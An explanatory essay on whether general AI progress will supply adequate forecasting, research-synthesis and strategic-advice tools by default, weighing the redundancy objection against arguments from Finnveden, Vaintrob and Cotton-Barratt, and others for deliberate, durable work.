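# Will General AI Progress Deliver Adequate Reasoning Tools in Time?

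## The question and the terms it needs

Reasoning tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true or decide what to do. Some forecast events, some gather and weigh research, and some compare possible courses of action. Since 2024, a small group of researchers has argued that people should build such tools deliberately and soon, so that governments and AI companies have them before AI forces the hardest decisions. The redundancy objection holds that work on these tools now is wasted, because general-purpose models keep improving and a stronger one will supply the same functions without anyone aiming for them.

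An episode from April 2026 illustrates the decisions involved. Finance ministers, central bankers and regulators were about to meet in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and most expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Little more than a week beforehand, the agenda changed because of Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. By the company's account, the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every big operating system and web browser. The Irish Times (2026) reported in *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* that the model then dominated the discussions. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said regulators would have to evaluate the threat quickly. Christine Lagarde, president of the European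 Central Bank, saw no governance framework for such things. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had already hastily called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting, according to City AM's *Wall Street chiefs summoned over 'nightmare' Anthropic cyber threat*. In remarks to the BBC that appear in MyJoyOnline's *Finance ministers and top bankers raise serious concerns about Mythos AI model*, Canada's finance minister called the problem an "unknown, unknown", unlike the Strait of Hormuz, whose location and size everyone knows.

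Suppose an official in one of those ministries has three weeks to draft a response. She asks a general chat assistant how likely it is that another company will release a comparable model, with fewer restrictions, within six months. She asks what research shows about whether such models help attackers more than defenders. Then she asks whether the ministry should order banks to test their systems now, seek early access to the model, or wait for an international framework. These are ordinary requests, and the assistant will answer them all fluently within minutes. Can she rely on the answers? If not, will next year's model fix that by itself, or will someone have to work on the problem specifically?

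The written debate on that question is short. Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, released Finnveden's *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024) on 3 January 2024. "Epistemics" means the ways in which people and institutions come to believe things. Lukas Finnveden, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy according to Forethought's author page, wrote it as one of a set of project lists for people who wanted to make advanced AI go well by means other than technical alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He returned to the subject in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) on 23 August 2024. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), released on 14 March 2025, widened the subject to include tools for negotiation and for countering particular dangers. All these texts favour deliberate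 work and treat the redundancy objection as a worry to answer. They also predate Mythos by a year or more, so their remarks about what AI systems cannot yet do need checking against later evidence.

### What the tools produce

The official's question about a rival release calls for a forecast. A forecast is a probability, say 0.7, attached to an event described precisely enough for anyone to tell later whether it happened. Whether it happened is the ground truth, an independent fact against which to score the forecast.

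The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the assistant assigns the release a probability of 0.7 and it happens, the assistant scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If no release comes, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

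A single question reveals little about skill. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. Its average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. If it had assigned 0.95 each time, its overconfidence would have raised the average to about 0.27, which is worse than the score of the person who always says 0.5, even though the assistant leaned the right way on seven questions. If events of some kind happen with frequency p and a forecaster gives all of them probability q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe. To score below p(1 − p), a forecaster needs enough information to tell the cases apart and give high probabilities to the events that will happen and low ones to the rest.

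Researchers can't score forecasts of future events until the outcomes are known. In past-casting, they avoid this wait by testing or training a forecaster on past events and hiding everything published after the forecast date. Finnveden warns that hiding later information is harder than it sounds, because publishers update web articles and an updated article can reveal the outcome.

The official's question about attackers and defenders calls for a research synthesis, which is an account of the evidence that cites its sources and makes clear how strong each piece is and where the pieces conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a human-made example. More than 100 independent experts reviewed what researchers knew about general-purpose AI before December 2025 and concluded that the balance between attackers and defenders remains uncertain. That conclusion will not resolve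 as true or false on a particular date. A reader can check that the sources exist and support the claims made from them, but will find it much harder to notice a study that the synthesis left out.

Strategic advice is a ranked set of options with reasons: test the banks' systems now, seek early access as well, do not wait for the framework, and reconsider if a rival model appears. It draws on forecasts and syntheses and adds a judgment about what matters, such as how much disruption to banking is worth accepting for a lower risk of attack. It is harder still to score, because the ministry will follow one course and nobody will see how the others would have turned out.

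### From a model to a tool

A trained model alone does none of this reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of an AI system into stages, which can be simplified to a sequence of five.

The chain starts with training on text and other data. Developers collect and filter a huge amount of it, then adjust the strengths of the connections inside the model until it predicts such material well. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model. It contains a great deal of information but doesn't yet behave much like an assistant.

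In post-training, developers give a model its habits by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward sometimes depends on what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can depend on an automatic check that the answer is correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger training runs.

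Scaffolding is the software around the model: prompts, search, tools, repeated runs and the rules for combining their answers. For the official's forecast, scaffolding might split her question into parts, search recent news on each, put the whole question to the model ten times and take the median of its answers. The interface determines what she sees. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that wraps several models in a chat window with web access and content filters. A chat window gives her a few paragraphs, but an interface made for forecasting could show the probability, the sources behind it and the tool's record on similar questions.

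The users at the end of the chain work in institutions with rules about confidential data, purchasing and who may sign off on what. Even a highly accurate tool will not change a ministry's decisions if the ministry's lawyers have not cleared it.

General progress strengthens some links much more than others. The table gives a rough division.

| Link | What general progress improves | What needs separate work |
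|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Breadth of knowledge, quality of inference | Reliable dates on the training data, so that past-casting gives honest results |
| Post-training | Following instructions, coding, mathematics, long tasks | Examples and rewards for forecasting, policy analysis and other work without an automatic check |
| Scaffolding | Web search, memory, use of ordinary software | Rules for combining forecasts, and searches confined to trustworthy sources |
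| Interface | General chat and document products | Displays of probabilities, sources and past accuracy |
| Users | Familiarity with assistants | Clearance, training and independent grounds for trust |

The right-hand column broadly matches the areas where Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think targeted effort can speed up an application: data and ways of grading performance, scaffolding and post-training, and barriers unrelated to AI. They add the allocation of computing power, which applies across the whole table. Finnveden likewise leaves general agents and methods for training on artificial data to industry, which has strong incentives to develop them.

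Post-training and scaffolding are the contested rows. An entry can move from the right-hand column to the middle one when a developer builds into its next model something that outsiders had assembled by hand. The redundancy objection is in effect a prediction that most entries will move this way. That prediction is least plausible for the users' row, because a better model doesn't by itself clear a ministry's legal review.

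A tool may also fail because of a step after training, even when the model itself is strong enough. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model can perform when someone draws out its abilities properly and how well it performs in ordinary use. In January 2024, Finnveden made a similar distinction between improving what models can do, perhaps latently, and getting better at drawing it out. He later gave the extreme example of an AI that learns to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only a list of prices. If the official's assistant gives her a vague answer, the model may be unable to forecast, or it may be able to forecast but habitually hedge, and these faults call for different remedies.

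### "By default", "crunch time" and "adequate"

A tool arrives *by default* if general model progress and ordinary market demand produce it, with no effort aimed at improving public or high-stakes judgment. The default includes a start-up that sells forecasts to hedge funds, and an AI company that trains its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) to cite sources because paying customers want it. A charity that pays for a public test of AI forecasting is not part of the default. The classification depends on the motive and funding behind the work, so the same piece of engineering can count as default in one case and not in another.

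The definition matters because deliberate work is valuable only to the extent that it makes a tool arrive earlier than it otherwise would. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) calls this difference counterfactual acceleration. If a good forecasting tool would reach finance ministries in March 2028 anyway, and a project gets it there in September 2027, the acceleration is six months. Those months matter a lot if a grave decision is made during them, and rather little otherwise.

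*Crunch time* is the period in which AI advances so fast that people must make decisions with lasting consequences within months or weeks. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used the phrase more narrowly in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. For her, crunch time begins when AI has automated most or all of the research that produces better AI, after which ten or more years' worth of progress might take a year or two, or even six months. Wiblin, who recorded the interview on 20 October 2025, put the interval before uncontrollably powerful systems at "perhaps a year or less" in his summary. Cotra mentioned windows of one, two and six years, so the length is a guess. The spring of 2026 had some of the haste of crunch time in the wider sense, but it is too early to tell whether the decisions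 officials made then will have lasting effects.

Most of the disagreement comes from unstated differences over what *adequate* means. A tool is adequate if it is accurate enough on the questions that matter, and if decision-makers have it and have good reason to trust it. The answer to the official's question depends on what counts as "enough" and "good reason", which can mean very different things.

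If she asks only that the assistant leave her better informed than three weeks of her own reading would, the redundancy objection looks strong. General assistants plausibly meet that standard already for much of her work, and the next model may well do better where they fall short.

If she instead needs to know how often the assistant is right on questions like hers, because her minister will risk a banking system on the answer, capability is only part of what she needs. Someone must also have put many such questions to the assistant, scored its answers by waiting for the outcomes or by past-casting, and published the scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness in practice. The report also concludes, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing techniques reduce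 failures such as fabricated information and misleading advice, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Newer models may have narrowed that shortfall, but she can't rely on the improvement until someone measures it.

The standard is higher still if several governments have to act together on the same analysis. Each then needs grounds to trust a tool built by a company in one of their countries, perhaps an auditor they all accept or a long public record. Such trust builds slowly, and Finnveden observed that whoever fills such a niche first may gain a semi-permanent advantage over competitors. The risk is trust lock-in, in which an early and widely trusted tool keeps its position after better ones exist.

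Finnveden sets a demanding standard for scope. By "ambitious epistemic assistance" he means AI that does a large amount of the work of finding things out, in forecasting, threat modelling or policy analysis, flexibly and at a scale that could make it extremely valuable. A program that automatically finds and combines randomised medical trials would not qualify, even if it worked perfectly, because it would hardly speed up strategic work as a whole. Two people could agree on every fact about current models and still disagree about whether adequate tools are on their way, because one would accept that program as adequate and the other would apply Finnveden's standard.

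## The case that general progress will deliver the tools

Someone who accepts a modest standard of adequacy has good reasons to leave reasoning tools to the AI companies. The redundancy objection combines several of these reasons. People can believe some of them and not others, so it helps to number them. In its strongest form the objection has five premises:

1. Forecasting, research synthesis and strategic advice draw on general abilities that AI companies already pay to improve.
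2. Buyers want these functions, and products made for paying customers will also serve people who make public or high-stakes decisions.
3. The next general model overtakes most of what people improvise around the current one.
4. Automated software development will soon make any tool that is still missing cheap to build.
5. The people and money needed to bring a tool forward slightly would do more good elsewhere.

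Premises 1 and 2 give the reasons the tools would arrive by default. Premise 3 limits how long an early lead lasts, and premise 4 covers whatever general models and the market leave out. If all four are true, working on the tools now barely changes when they arrive, and if premise 5 is also true, that work is wasted.

The objection can hold even if general models turn out to be poor at comparing policy options. If software is cheap enough to produce by then, a ministry can still have an AI system build a dedicated tool for the task. So critics can't refute the objection just by pointing out weaknesses in current models.

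### Shared abilities and willing buyers

The ministry official's questions show why premise 1 is plausible. To estimate the chance of a rival release, her assistant has to find recent news, judge which reports are reliable, recall how quickly competitors caught up in the past, and combine all this into a probability. To summarise the research on attack and defence, it has to read long documents and keep track of which one each claim came from. A company that wants to sell a better coding or office assistant needs to improve most of the same abilities.

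*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) gives further reasons to expect general progress to deliver these tools. Ozzie Gooen, who has spent several years making decision-analysis software, uses "AI intellectual" to mean a system capable of sophisticated strategic analysis and judgment. He observes that the commentators and forecasters his community trusts most work mainly from public information, which an AI system can read too. He also answers the worry that AI improves only at tasks that can be checked automatically. He argues that models have become better at programming tasks that are hard to check, such as writing simple code that fits well into a large existing program.

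Gooen makes these points to encourage people to build AI intellectuals, but they equally support the redundancy objection. If strategic analysis needs nothing beyond existing AI methods, companies that improve those methods for other reasons may build AI intellectuals first. His evidence consists of analogies and his own experience with such software, so it makes premise 1 believable but doesn't establish it.

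The clearest concession about market demand comes from 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote in September 2025 to interest people in this work. It grants that companies have growing incentives to build AI products for commercially valuable tasks, and that financial trading may produce advanced forecasting tools by default. AI companies may also be better placed than outsiders to build these tools. In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden thought that frontier companies and governments would probably have a big advantage in accelerating such tools once transformative AI arrives, because they would have access to the frontier models.

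The second half of premise 2 is less certain. A hedge fund that pays for better predictions of bond prices has no reason to pay for a forecast of when a rival company will release a dangerous model, let alone share one with a ministry.

### What happens when the next model arrives

Premise 3 has the best concrete illustration, which concerns a tool for research synthesis. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, a 2026 post for people who build AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), recounts the history of open-deep-research. This program, by Lance Martin, researches a topic and writes a report on it.

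In 2024, models could not reliably decide when to use a search engine or other tool, so Martin's first version made those decisions in ordinary program code. One call to the model split the request into sections, several workers researched and wrote them in parallel, and a final step joined the results. By early 2025 models could use tools well, and Martin rebuilt the program as a team of agents. He kept the parallel writing that had made the first version possible, but it now made the reports worse, because the agents communicated poorly and their sections did not fit together. The reports improved when he moved all the writing into a single final step.

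The post predicts that almost all scaffolding of this kind will be absorbed into the next generation of models. It treats the pattern as a case of Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that encode human insight into a problem. It also contains an apparent counterexample. Letta Code, an outside product designed around memory, reportedly scored 59.1% on a benchmark that rewards memory, while Anthropic's own Claude Code scored 41.6% with the same model. That result is compatible with premise 3, under which outsiders may win for the lifetime of a model but do not stay ahead.

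Premise 4 extends the argument to tools that no company has bothered to make. The post gives a small example from Gregor Zunic of Browser Use, whose software lets an agent operate a web browser. The software is only about 600 lines long, and the agent can edit part of it. When the agent needs to upload a file and has no function for it, it writes one and continues. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a similar process on a much larger scale. It predicts that as AI automates more research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly.

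Adding a missing upload function is much easier than building a forecasting service that a finance ministry could rely on. Forethought itself says that the hard part will eventually be getting people to trust the right tools and keeping those tools accurate in areas where accuracy is difficult to verify. Premise 4 is therefore much stronger as a claim about building tools than as a claim about their adequacy.

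### How little a head start might be worth

A successful project may achieve very little if it only makes a tool arrive sooner. Suppose it brings a forecasting tool forward by three months, and one grave decision will fall in the next five years, with every month equally likely. The chance that the decision falls within those three months is 3/60, or 5%. If the tool would improve one such decision in five, the project has a 1% chance of improving this one. The people involved could reasonably ask whether two years of work on technical alignment would offer better odds of making a difference.

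These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to the 5%. If grave decisions cluster in a short period that people can see coming, a project can aim for that period, and the 5% could become 50% or more. Premise 5 is strong only for someone who thinks these decisions are spread out or impossible to predict.

Gooen reports that some people hold a more extreme view. They expect AI forecasters to be useless until they surpass humans, at which point human input becomes obsolete. If so, there would be no useful intermediate product to accelerate. Gooen compares the likely path to that of self-driving cars, where driver assistance was useful long before full autonomy. The comparison seems right for research assistance, which can save an analyst time even if she has to catch its mistakes. It is less clearly right for a single probability from a system with a poor record, which may be worse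 than no number.

### The futility dynamics

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for accelerating useful applications, but they concede in their second appendix that strong and lasting boosts will be hard to achieve. They describe four "futility dynamics," or processes that shrink counterfactual acceleration.

Investors tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves little room for anyone else. For example, a charity that wanted to improve short-term forecasts of interest rates would be competing with banks and funds that have paid for such forecasts for decades and have already hired many of the people who make them well. The charity would have far less to spend than they do, and if it did build something good, it would probably be only weeks ahead of a commercial product.

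Investors may also spend less when philanthropic money comes in. Suppose they would have put £10 million into fact-checking tools, because they expect no further profit beyond that amount. If a foundation contributes £3 million and the investors respond by cutting their own spending to £7 million, the total is still £10 million, and the foundation has in effect paid for whatever they do with the other £3 million. In a recorded interview with Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse pointed out that this could well be some random application with no particular benefit. The substitution also makes it harder for early gains to build on one another, since progress returns to its old path unless the foundation keeps paying.

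Later automation can make the same work easy to replicate. Suppose a team spends 2026 going through 5,000 old government forecasts by hand, recording what each predicted and what happened. If an AI system can do this from the archives over a weekend in 2028, the team's year of labour has made the records available only about a year earlier. Moorhouse compared this to the early days of personal computing, when someone might have spent heavily on special computer designs for scientific research, although five years of Moore's law (the steady, rapid growth in the number of components on a chip) would have made the same capability very cheap.

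The fourth possibility is that the work is useless by the time it is finished. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of automated translation, where deep learning made earlier tools obsolete. Those tools relied on hand-written grammar rules or large tables of matching phrases, and years of work on them lost most of its value once neural networks learned to translate whole sentences from examples. The same could happen to prompts written to make a vague assistant state probabilities. They might not work on the next model, or that model might state probabilities without them.

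Work that will become obsolete calls for a different decision from work that will become easy to replicate. The hand-made record of old forecasts would still be useful in 2028, so its makers have to ask whether a year's head start justifies the effort. The prompts would be useless by then, and their makers have to ask whether they will do any good before the next model arrives. Even in translation, some earlier work kept its value. Collections of sentences paired with their translations remained useful because the neural networks trained on them too. This fits the appendix's preference for high-quality datasets over scaffolding written for a particular model.

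Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not think the futility dynamics are decisive, partly because markets might take a year or two to adjust. But they do not estimate how strong any of the four dynamics is, and translation is their only historical case. In the conversation with Moorhouse, Vaintrob accepted that people should expect their effect to fade after a while. She and a supporter of the redundancy objection therefore disagree mostly about how long that will take and what might happen in the meantime.

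### Who actually holds this view

Most statements of the objection come from people who then answer it. Moorhouse raised it as an interviewer, and Qureshi asks on the reader's behalf why anyone shouldn't wait for commercial products and do something else. Gooen attributes part of it to unnamed people who assume that good strategic AI would be so valuable that technology companies are bound to do the job well. He disagrees because he thinks few people take much notice of accurate intellectual work.

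We found no one who defends all five premises as their own view, and only two who defend parts of the argument.

One of the two is a reader who replied publicly to the Forethought proposal of March 2025. The reader expected reasoning and coordination tools to be built mostly by default, since politicians, business leaders and academics all want to know which policies will be popular or which papers will replicate. The proposal suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should make AI applications a focus. The reader preferred closer to 5%, and wanted the effort to go mainly into automating research on AI safety, governance and strategy, where companies have less incentive to invest. This partly supports premises 2 and 5, but the exception is large, because an AI system that researches AI governance and strategy is itself a reasoning tool, and arguably the kind that matters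 most in crunch time.

*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* argues firmly for premise 3 but applies it to agents in general. The post offers no view on whether governments will get good advice or whether charities should pay for it.

This silence may mean that the objection is common among people who have no reason to write about it, since anyone who expects the tools to arrive anyway will work on something else. It may also mean that the objection is something of a straw man that advocates of deliberate work find convenient to refute. The first explanation seems more likely, given how natural the argument is, but no survey confirms it. Gooen suspects that the objections he hears often aren't people's real reasons, and he invited sceptics to state their core reservations. One reader answered that strategic advice is difficult to test, which is a separate problem. No committed defender has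 replied to the counterarguments, so the version with five premises is a reconstruction.

### What would show the premises to be wrong

Premise 1 would fail if judgment improved much more slowly than coding. The best measurements of this come from forecasting, with weaker evidence from research synthesis and strategic advice. The premise would also fail in practice if the elicitation gap stayed wide, meaning that chat assistants could judge a question well but did not give a clear answer by default.

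Premise 2 depends on what the market neglects, and on whether products that people buy for other purposes also improve public decisions. Earlier information technologies provide some evidence on the second question, since people adopted them widely without anyone ensuring that they improved judgment. Premise 3 depends on whether specialised tools have kept their lead when new general models appeared.

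Premises 4 and 5 both depend on timing. A ministry that can build a tool in a day may still need a year to test and approve it. If it needs the tool for a decision due in a month, that delay would make the tool too late to use.

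## The case for deliberate effort, and for doing only what lasts

The best-developed replies to the redundancy objection come from people who accept much of it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt grant that the market will eventually supply most useful applications, but they think deliberate effort can make some arrive months sooner, and they want many people to move into the work. Finnveden expects much of that work to lose its value within a couple of years, so he looks for projects whose value will last.

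### Months rather than decades

In their March 2025 proposal for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key application forward by decades, because somebody will want to sell a valuable application once it becomes feasible. But markets take time to respond. AI is attracting money and talent because it has more good opportunities than people pursuing them, so adding effort to a neglected application should get it finished sooner. The gain may be only weeks or a few months for products that are fashionable or have obvious commercial value. They think it could be many months or even years where demand is weak, few people can picture the product, or the obstacle lies outside AI.

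These figures are judgments, and nobody has measured the delays. The nearest thing to evidence is Vaintrob's remark, in her interview with Moorhouse, that the underlying abilities often exist for months before anyone turns them into something usable. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden wrote for Forethought in April 2026, makes the same point about reasoning tools. They say that weak models were the main obstacle two years earlier. By 2026 they were fairly confident that people could build a number of very useful tools on existing models, and that nobody had yet done so. If they are right, general progress had supplied the ability without the tools. A supporter of the redundancy objection could reply that nobody built these tools because there was little demand for them, and the essay offers no test that would settle the matter.

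According to the appendices by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, a head start of a few months is worth having in two cases. The first is when it comes at a crucial time, for instance when it lets a protective tool arrive before the danger it counters. The second is when its benefits last because early progress makes later progress easier. For example, a forecasting tool that generates useful training data helps improve the tools that replace it.

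### The four levers

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt focus on four inputs to an application other than learning algorithms. They exclude algorithms because a better one improves nearly everything at once.

Data and evaluation methods affect what a model can learn. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of mistakes that others have already identified to train an assistant that warns people before they make a serious one. People who want to automate research in a field could save the working notes and conversations that finished papers leave out. The way answers are graded can matter as much as the examples. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, could improve by playing against itself because the rules always determined who had won. A benchmark can also give developers a target even if nobody trains on it directly. Sometimes the cheapest approach is to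 offer a prize for a better benchmark.

Scaffolding and post-training affect how much of a model's existing ability reaches the user. Vaintrob recalled late-2023 research by Epoch, an organisation that studies AI trends, which found that such improvements could be worth as much as 5 to 30 times more computing power in the original training. She was speaking from memory about models that are now old, so the range shows only that the effect can be large. She argued that even if the next major model makes the improvement obsolete, the improved tool could still be valuable if serious problems arise before then.

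As AI takes over more research and development, the allocation of computing power increasingly determines which applications improve. A company that wants a better negotiation tool today hires a team, but later it may assign chips to automated researchers instead. A small number of people, mostly company leaders and officials, make these decisions, so influencing the allocation means persuading them before they decide. Vaintrob expected people to regret starting late on this persuasion and on preparing slow-moving institutions, because both take so long.

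Work on barriers outside AI lets more people use a tool that already works. The ministry official may need a version that keeps confidential bank data on the ministry's own machines, or an interface that her colleagues can learn in an hour. Other users may need a trusted name on the product.

A group can do much of this without anyone else's agreement, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see as a large advantage over trying to slow down dangerous applications. It takes only one developer to make a useful product, but if one developer abandons a risky product, another may build it. The advantage is smallest for computing power, which someone else usually controls.

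### Where the 30% comes from

How many people should do this? The roughly 30% of the existential-risk field that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend is their figure for 2025, and they think more than half could reasonably be working on related projects by the time these applications are a big deal. (Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.)

They arrive at the figure by comparing this work with what those people would otherwise do. They expect it to have more influence than direct technical research, because someone who shapes an AI application can direct far more labour than their own. They also think few people have explored it relative to its importance. They think it has room for more people than political work does, since many teams can each build their own tool, while advocates compete for the attention of the same few officials. A footnote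 to the Forethought proposal adds that this work may be better than policy work if AI advances faster than governments can respond. They also see benefits in entering a field early.

These reasons don't justify choosing 30% over 15% or 50%, and Vaintrob called the figure "just a loose number". She guessed that reaching it would require at least a fivefold increase, which implies that at most about 6% of the field was doing such work in early 2025. The critic who preferred 5% was therefore recommending close to the existing level. Vaintrob said she would lower her figure under some conditions, such as a plateau in AI capabilities or very slow adoption.

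The 30% also covers much more than reasoning tools. It includes software for negotiating and verifying treaties, systems that detect new pathogens, and the automation of AI safety research. Someone could accept the whole argument and still put only a small part of the 30% into forecasting, research synthesis and strategic advice.

### Finnveden's two tests

In an August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden writes that improving AI's ability to forecast or analyse policy in the short run seems straightforward, but he expects many of the resulting improvements not to matter after a couple of years. He therefore considers a project durable only if greater computing power won't solve the problem anyway and industry doesn't already have strong reasons to solve it.

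The computing test is easy to misread, because Finnveden also tells people to favour projects that use a lot of computation. He wants to avoid hand-coded insight because he has Sutton's bitter lesson in mind. A method that turns extra computing power into better forecasts becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper, but someone still has to devise it.

The industry test depends partly on a contrast between understanding and building. Finnveden uses "understanding" to mean forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and "building" to mean work such as coding, biological research, robotics and AI research. He sees four differences. Builders usually find out sooner whether something works, and they can make more use of precise mathematical models. They can also divide a problem into specialised parts, whereas someone trying to understand a political crisis has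 to combine messy information from many fields. Finally, political bias distorts builders' work less.

Finnveden admits exceptions to all four differences. Epidemiologists use precise models to understand an outbreak, and engineers can wait years to learn whether a bridge design was sound. But if the differences hold often enough, methods that improve understanding will differ somewhat from methods that improve building, and people can advance one ahead of the other. Finnveden suspects, though he says he is not confident, that advancing understanding first would be good, because new technologies could cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding could reduce those risks.

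### Direct and indirect routes

A project can fail both tests and still do some good. Finnveden distinguishes direct work, which tries to improve the tools or the rules for using them, from indirect work, which tries to get people to invest and prepare by showing them what such tools will soon be able to do. Indirect work could include building a forecasting service for a few officials, or a benchmark that makes progress visible.

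Indirect work, such as building a demonstration, is easier in several ways. The makers get feedback quickly, the demonstration doesn't have to work with later models, and people keep what they learned from it even if a large AI company outcompetes the organisation behind it. A demonstration may also prompt governments to demand more openness from AI companies by showing officials how large an advantage in forecasting and analysis those companies could gain. It also starts to build the track record that people will later need to decide whether to trust the tool.

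Finnveden was unsure that a demonstration in one field would change minds, because people may judge AI mainly by their general sense of how clever the latest model is. The events of April 2026 lend his doubt some support. A general model's skill at finding software flaws changed the ministers' agenda, and no forecasting demonstration had had a comparable effect. But that is one case, and the model posed a direct threat to the people it alarmed.

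He also considers why careful forecasting has never caught on widely among humans. He guesses that its methods help, but not enough for a skilled forecaster with no experience of a profession to outcompete the people already in it, who are slow to change their habits. He expects the methods to spread more easily with AI, because developers already score their models numerically and a model that eventually outperforms human experts in many ways will give institutions a strong reason to switch. On balance, he favours the indirect route "only somewhat".

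Temporary improvements can have the same kind of value. The people who make them may learn how to improve the next model faster, and an official who has used a mediocre tool may be more willing to adopt a good one. *AI for Epistemics*, an essay from April 2026, makes the stronger claim that feedback loops could push society towards much better or much worse ways of forming beliefs than ever before, which would make early work unusually important. If so, even a tool that lasts only a year might have permanent effects, good or bad.

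### Three projects under the tests

Suppose a team writes a detailed forecasting prompt that instructs a model to find out how often similar events have happened, list reasons on each side, adjust the estimate and state a probability. The prompt seems to clearly fail the computing test, because it spells out human advice that a stronger model may not need. Finnveden expects the forecasting systems that matter most to use past frequencies flexibly, as good human forecasters do, rather than in a fixed step. The prompt also does badly on the industry test, since AI companies have strong reason to make models reason well without special instructions.

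The team may still be right to write the prompt. It takes an afternoon, so a week of use can justify the effort, and the official could use it immediately on her question about a rival release. Finnveden's tests measure how long a project's value lasts, not how much effort it takes, so they are much more useful for planning two years of work than for deciding how to spend an afternoon.

An automatic generator of forecasting questions does better. One model writes questions about what newspapers will report, others forecast the answers, and another later reads the papers and grades the forecasts. More computing power yields more questions and more practice. Finnveden judges that the project passes both tests, but it seems to pass the industry test less clearly, because a trading firm or an AI company that wanted better forecasts could easily have the same idea.

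His main worry in 2024 was that models might not yet be quite good enough, and that the job might be significantly easier one generation later. The tests don't fully address this worry, because they cover whether work will become obsolete but not whether it will become easy to replicate. A generator could remain useful for years and still give its makers a head start of only a few months. A team that starts early learns sooner what the difficulties are, such as questions so loosely worded that two readers would mark them differently. Whether that knowledge justifies starting early depends on how soon someone else would have acquired it.

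The third project is a dataset of expert judgments. If 30 policy analysts each graded ten draft memos a week for 20 weeks and wrote down their reasons, they would produce 6,000 graded memos. A larger model can't recover judgments that nobody recorded, and the grading takes 20 weeks however fast the chips are. Finnveden's advice to make use of computation rather than human knowledge seems to count against this project too, but in the same essay he lists training on feedback from policy analysts, AI strategy researchers and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting) as one way to improve understanding. The 2026 essay for Forethought recommends collecting human judgments now because the work proceeds at human speed and more AI labour may not speed it up much.

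How long the dataset stays useful depends on how developers use it. Later models that already outperform the analysts may learn little from imitating them. Developers could still check those models against the analysts' grades, which took months to collect and which the models did not write. But the grades measure what analysts approve of, and analysts may approve of a persuasive memo that is wrong. The 2026 essay raises this danger for conceptual research, where training on what people find helpful could reward persuasiveness over truth. The team could reduce the problem by choosing memos that make predictions and later recording what happened.

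Whether the dataset passes the industry test depends on its subject. An AI company has customers who will pay for sound judgment about contracts or accounts, so it may well collect those grades itself. Fewer customers want advice on how a finance ministry should respond to a dangerous model. Of the three projects, a dataset on questions like the ministry's seems the most likely to add something that would not otherwise exist in time, provided its makers check the experts' judgments against outcomes where they can.

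### Could better reasoning tools bring the danger closer?

Building reasoning tools earlier could lead to dangerous AI systems sooner, because a tool that helps a ministry weigh evidence could also help an AI company decide which experiments to run. Both sides have so far assumed that it is better to have the tools earlier.

In their appendix, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt separate applications that are peripheral to AI progress from those that could feed into it. A negotiation tool is peripheral. It might add to the excitement that draws investment into AI, or it might draw talented people away from more dangerous work, and they expect the net effect to be very small. Automated research in one field could feed into AI progress because its methods may spread to other fields. For applications of this kind, they compare the benefit of having the application sooner with how much better off the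 world would have been if AI as a whole had advanced more slowly.

As an invented example, suppose a tool gives governments six extra months of good forecasts but also brings dangerous AI forward by two weeks. Those two weeks would have gone into safety research, legislation and testing. The project is worthwhile if the forecasts improve the response to AI by more than losing the two weeks weakens it. The appendix doesn't estimate either quantity for any real tool. It argues only that some applications will probably be worth the faster AI progress they cause, however much someone dislikes that progress. A footnote to the main proposal suggests that people who use benchmarks to speed up an application can limit this effect by choosing ones that improve performance on the target task with little spillover to other tasks.

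Reasoning tools probably spill over into general AI capabilities more than negotiation tools do. One reader of the 2026 essay for Forethought objected that making AI generally better at working out what is true will also make it more capable, perhaps to the same degree, because so much of research consists of identifying the problem and seeing what follows from the evidence. The reader doubted, though, that capability had to rise quite as much.

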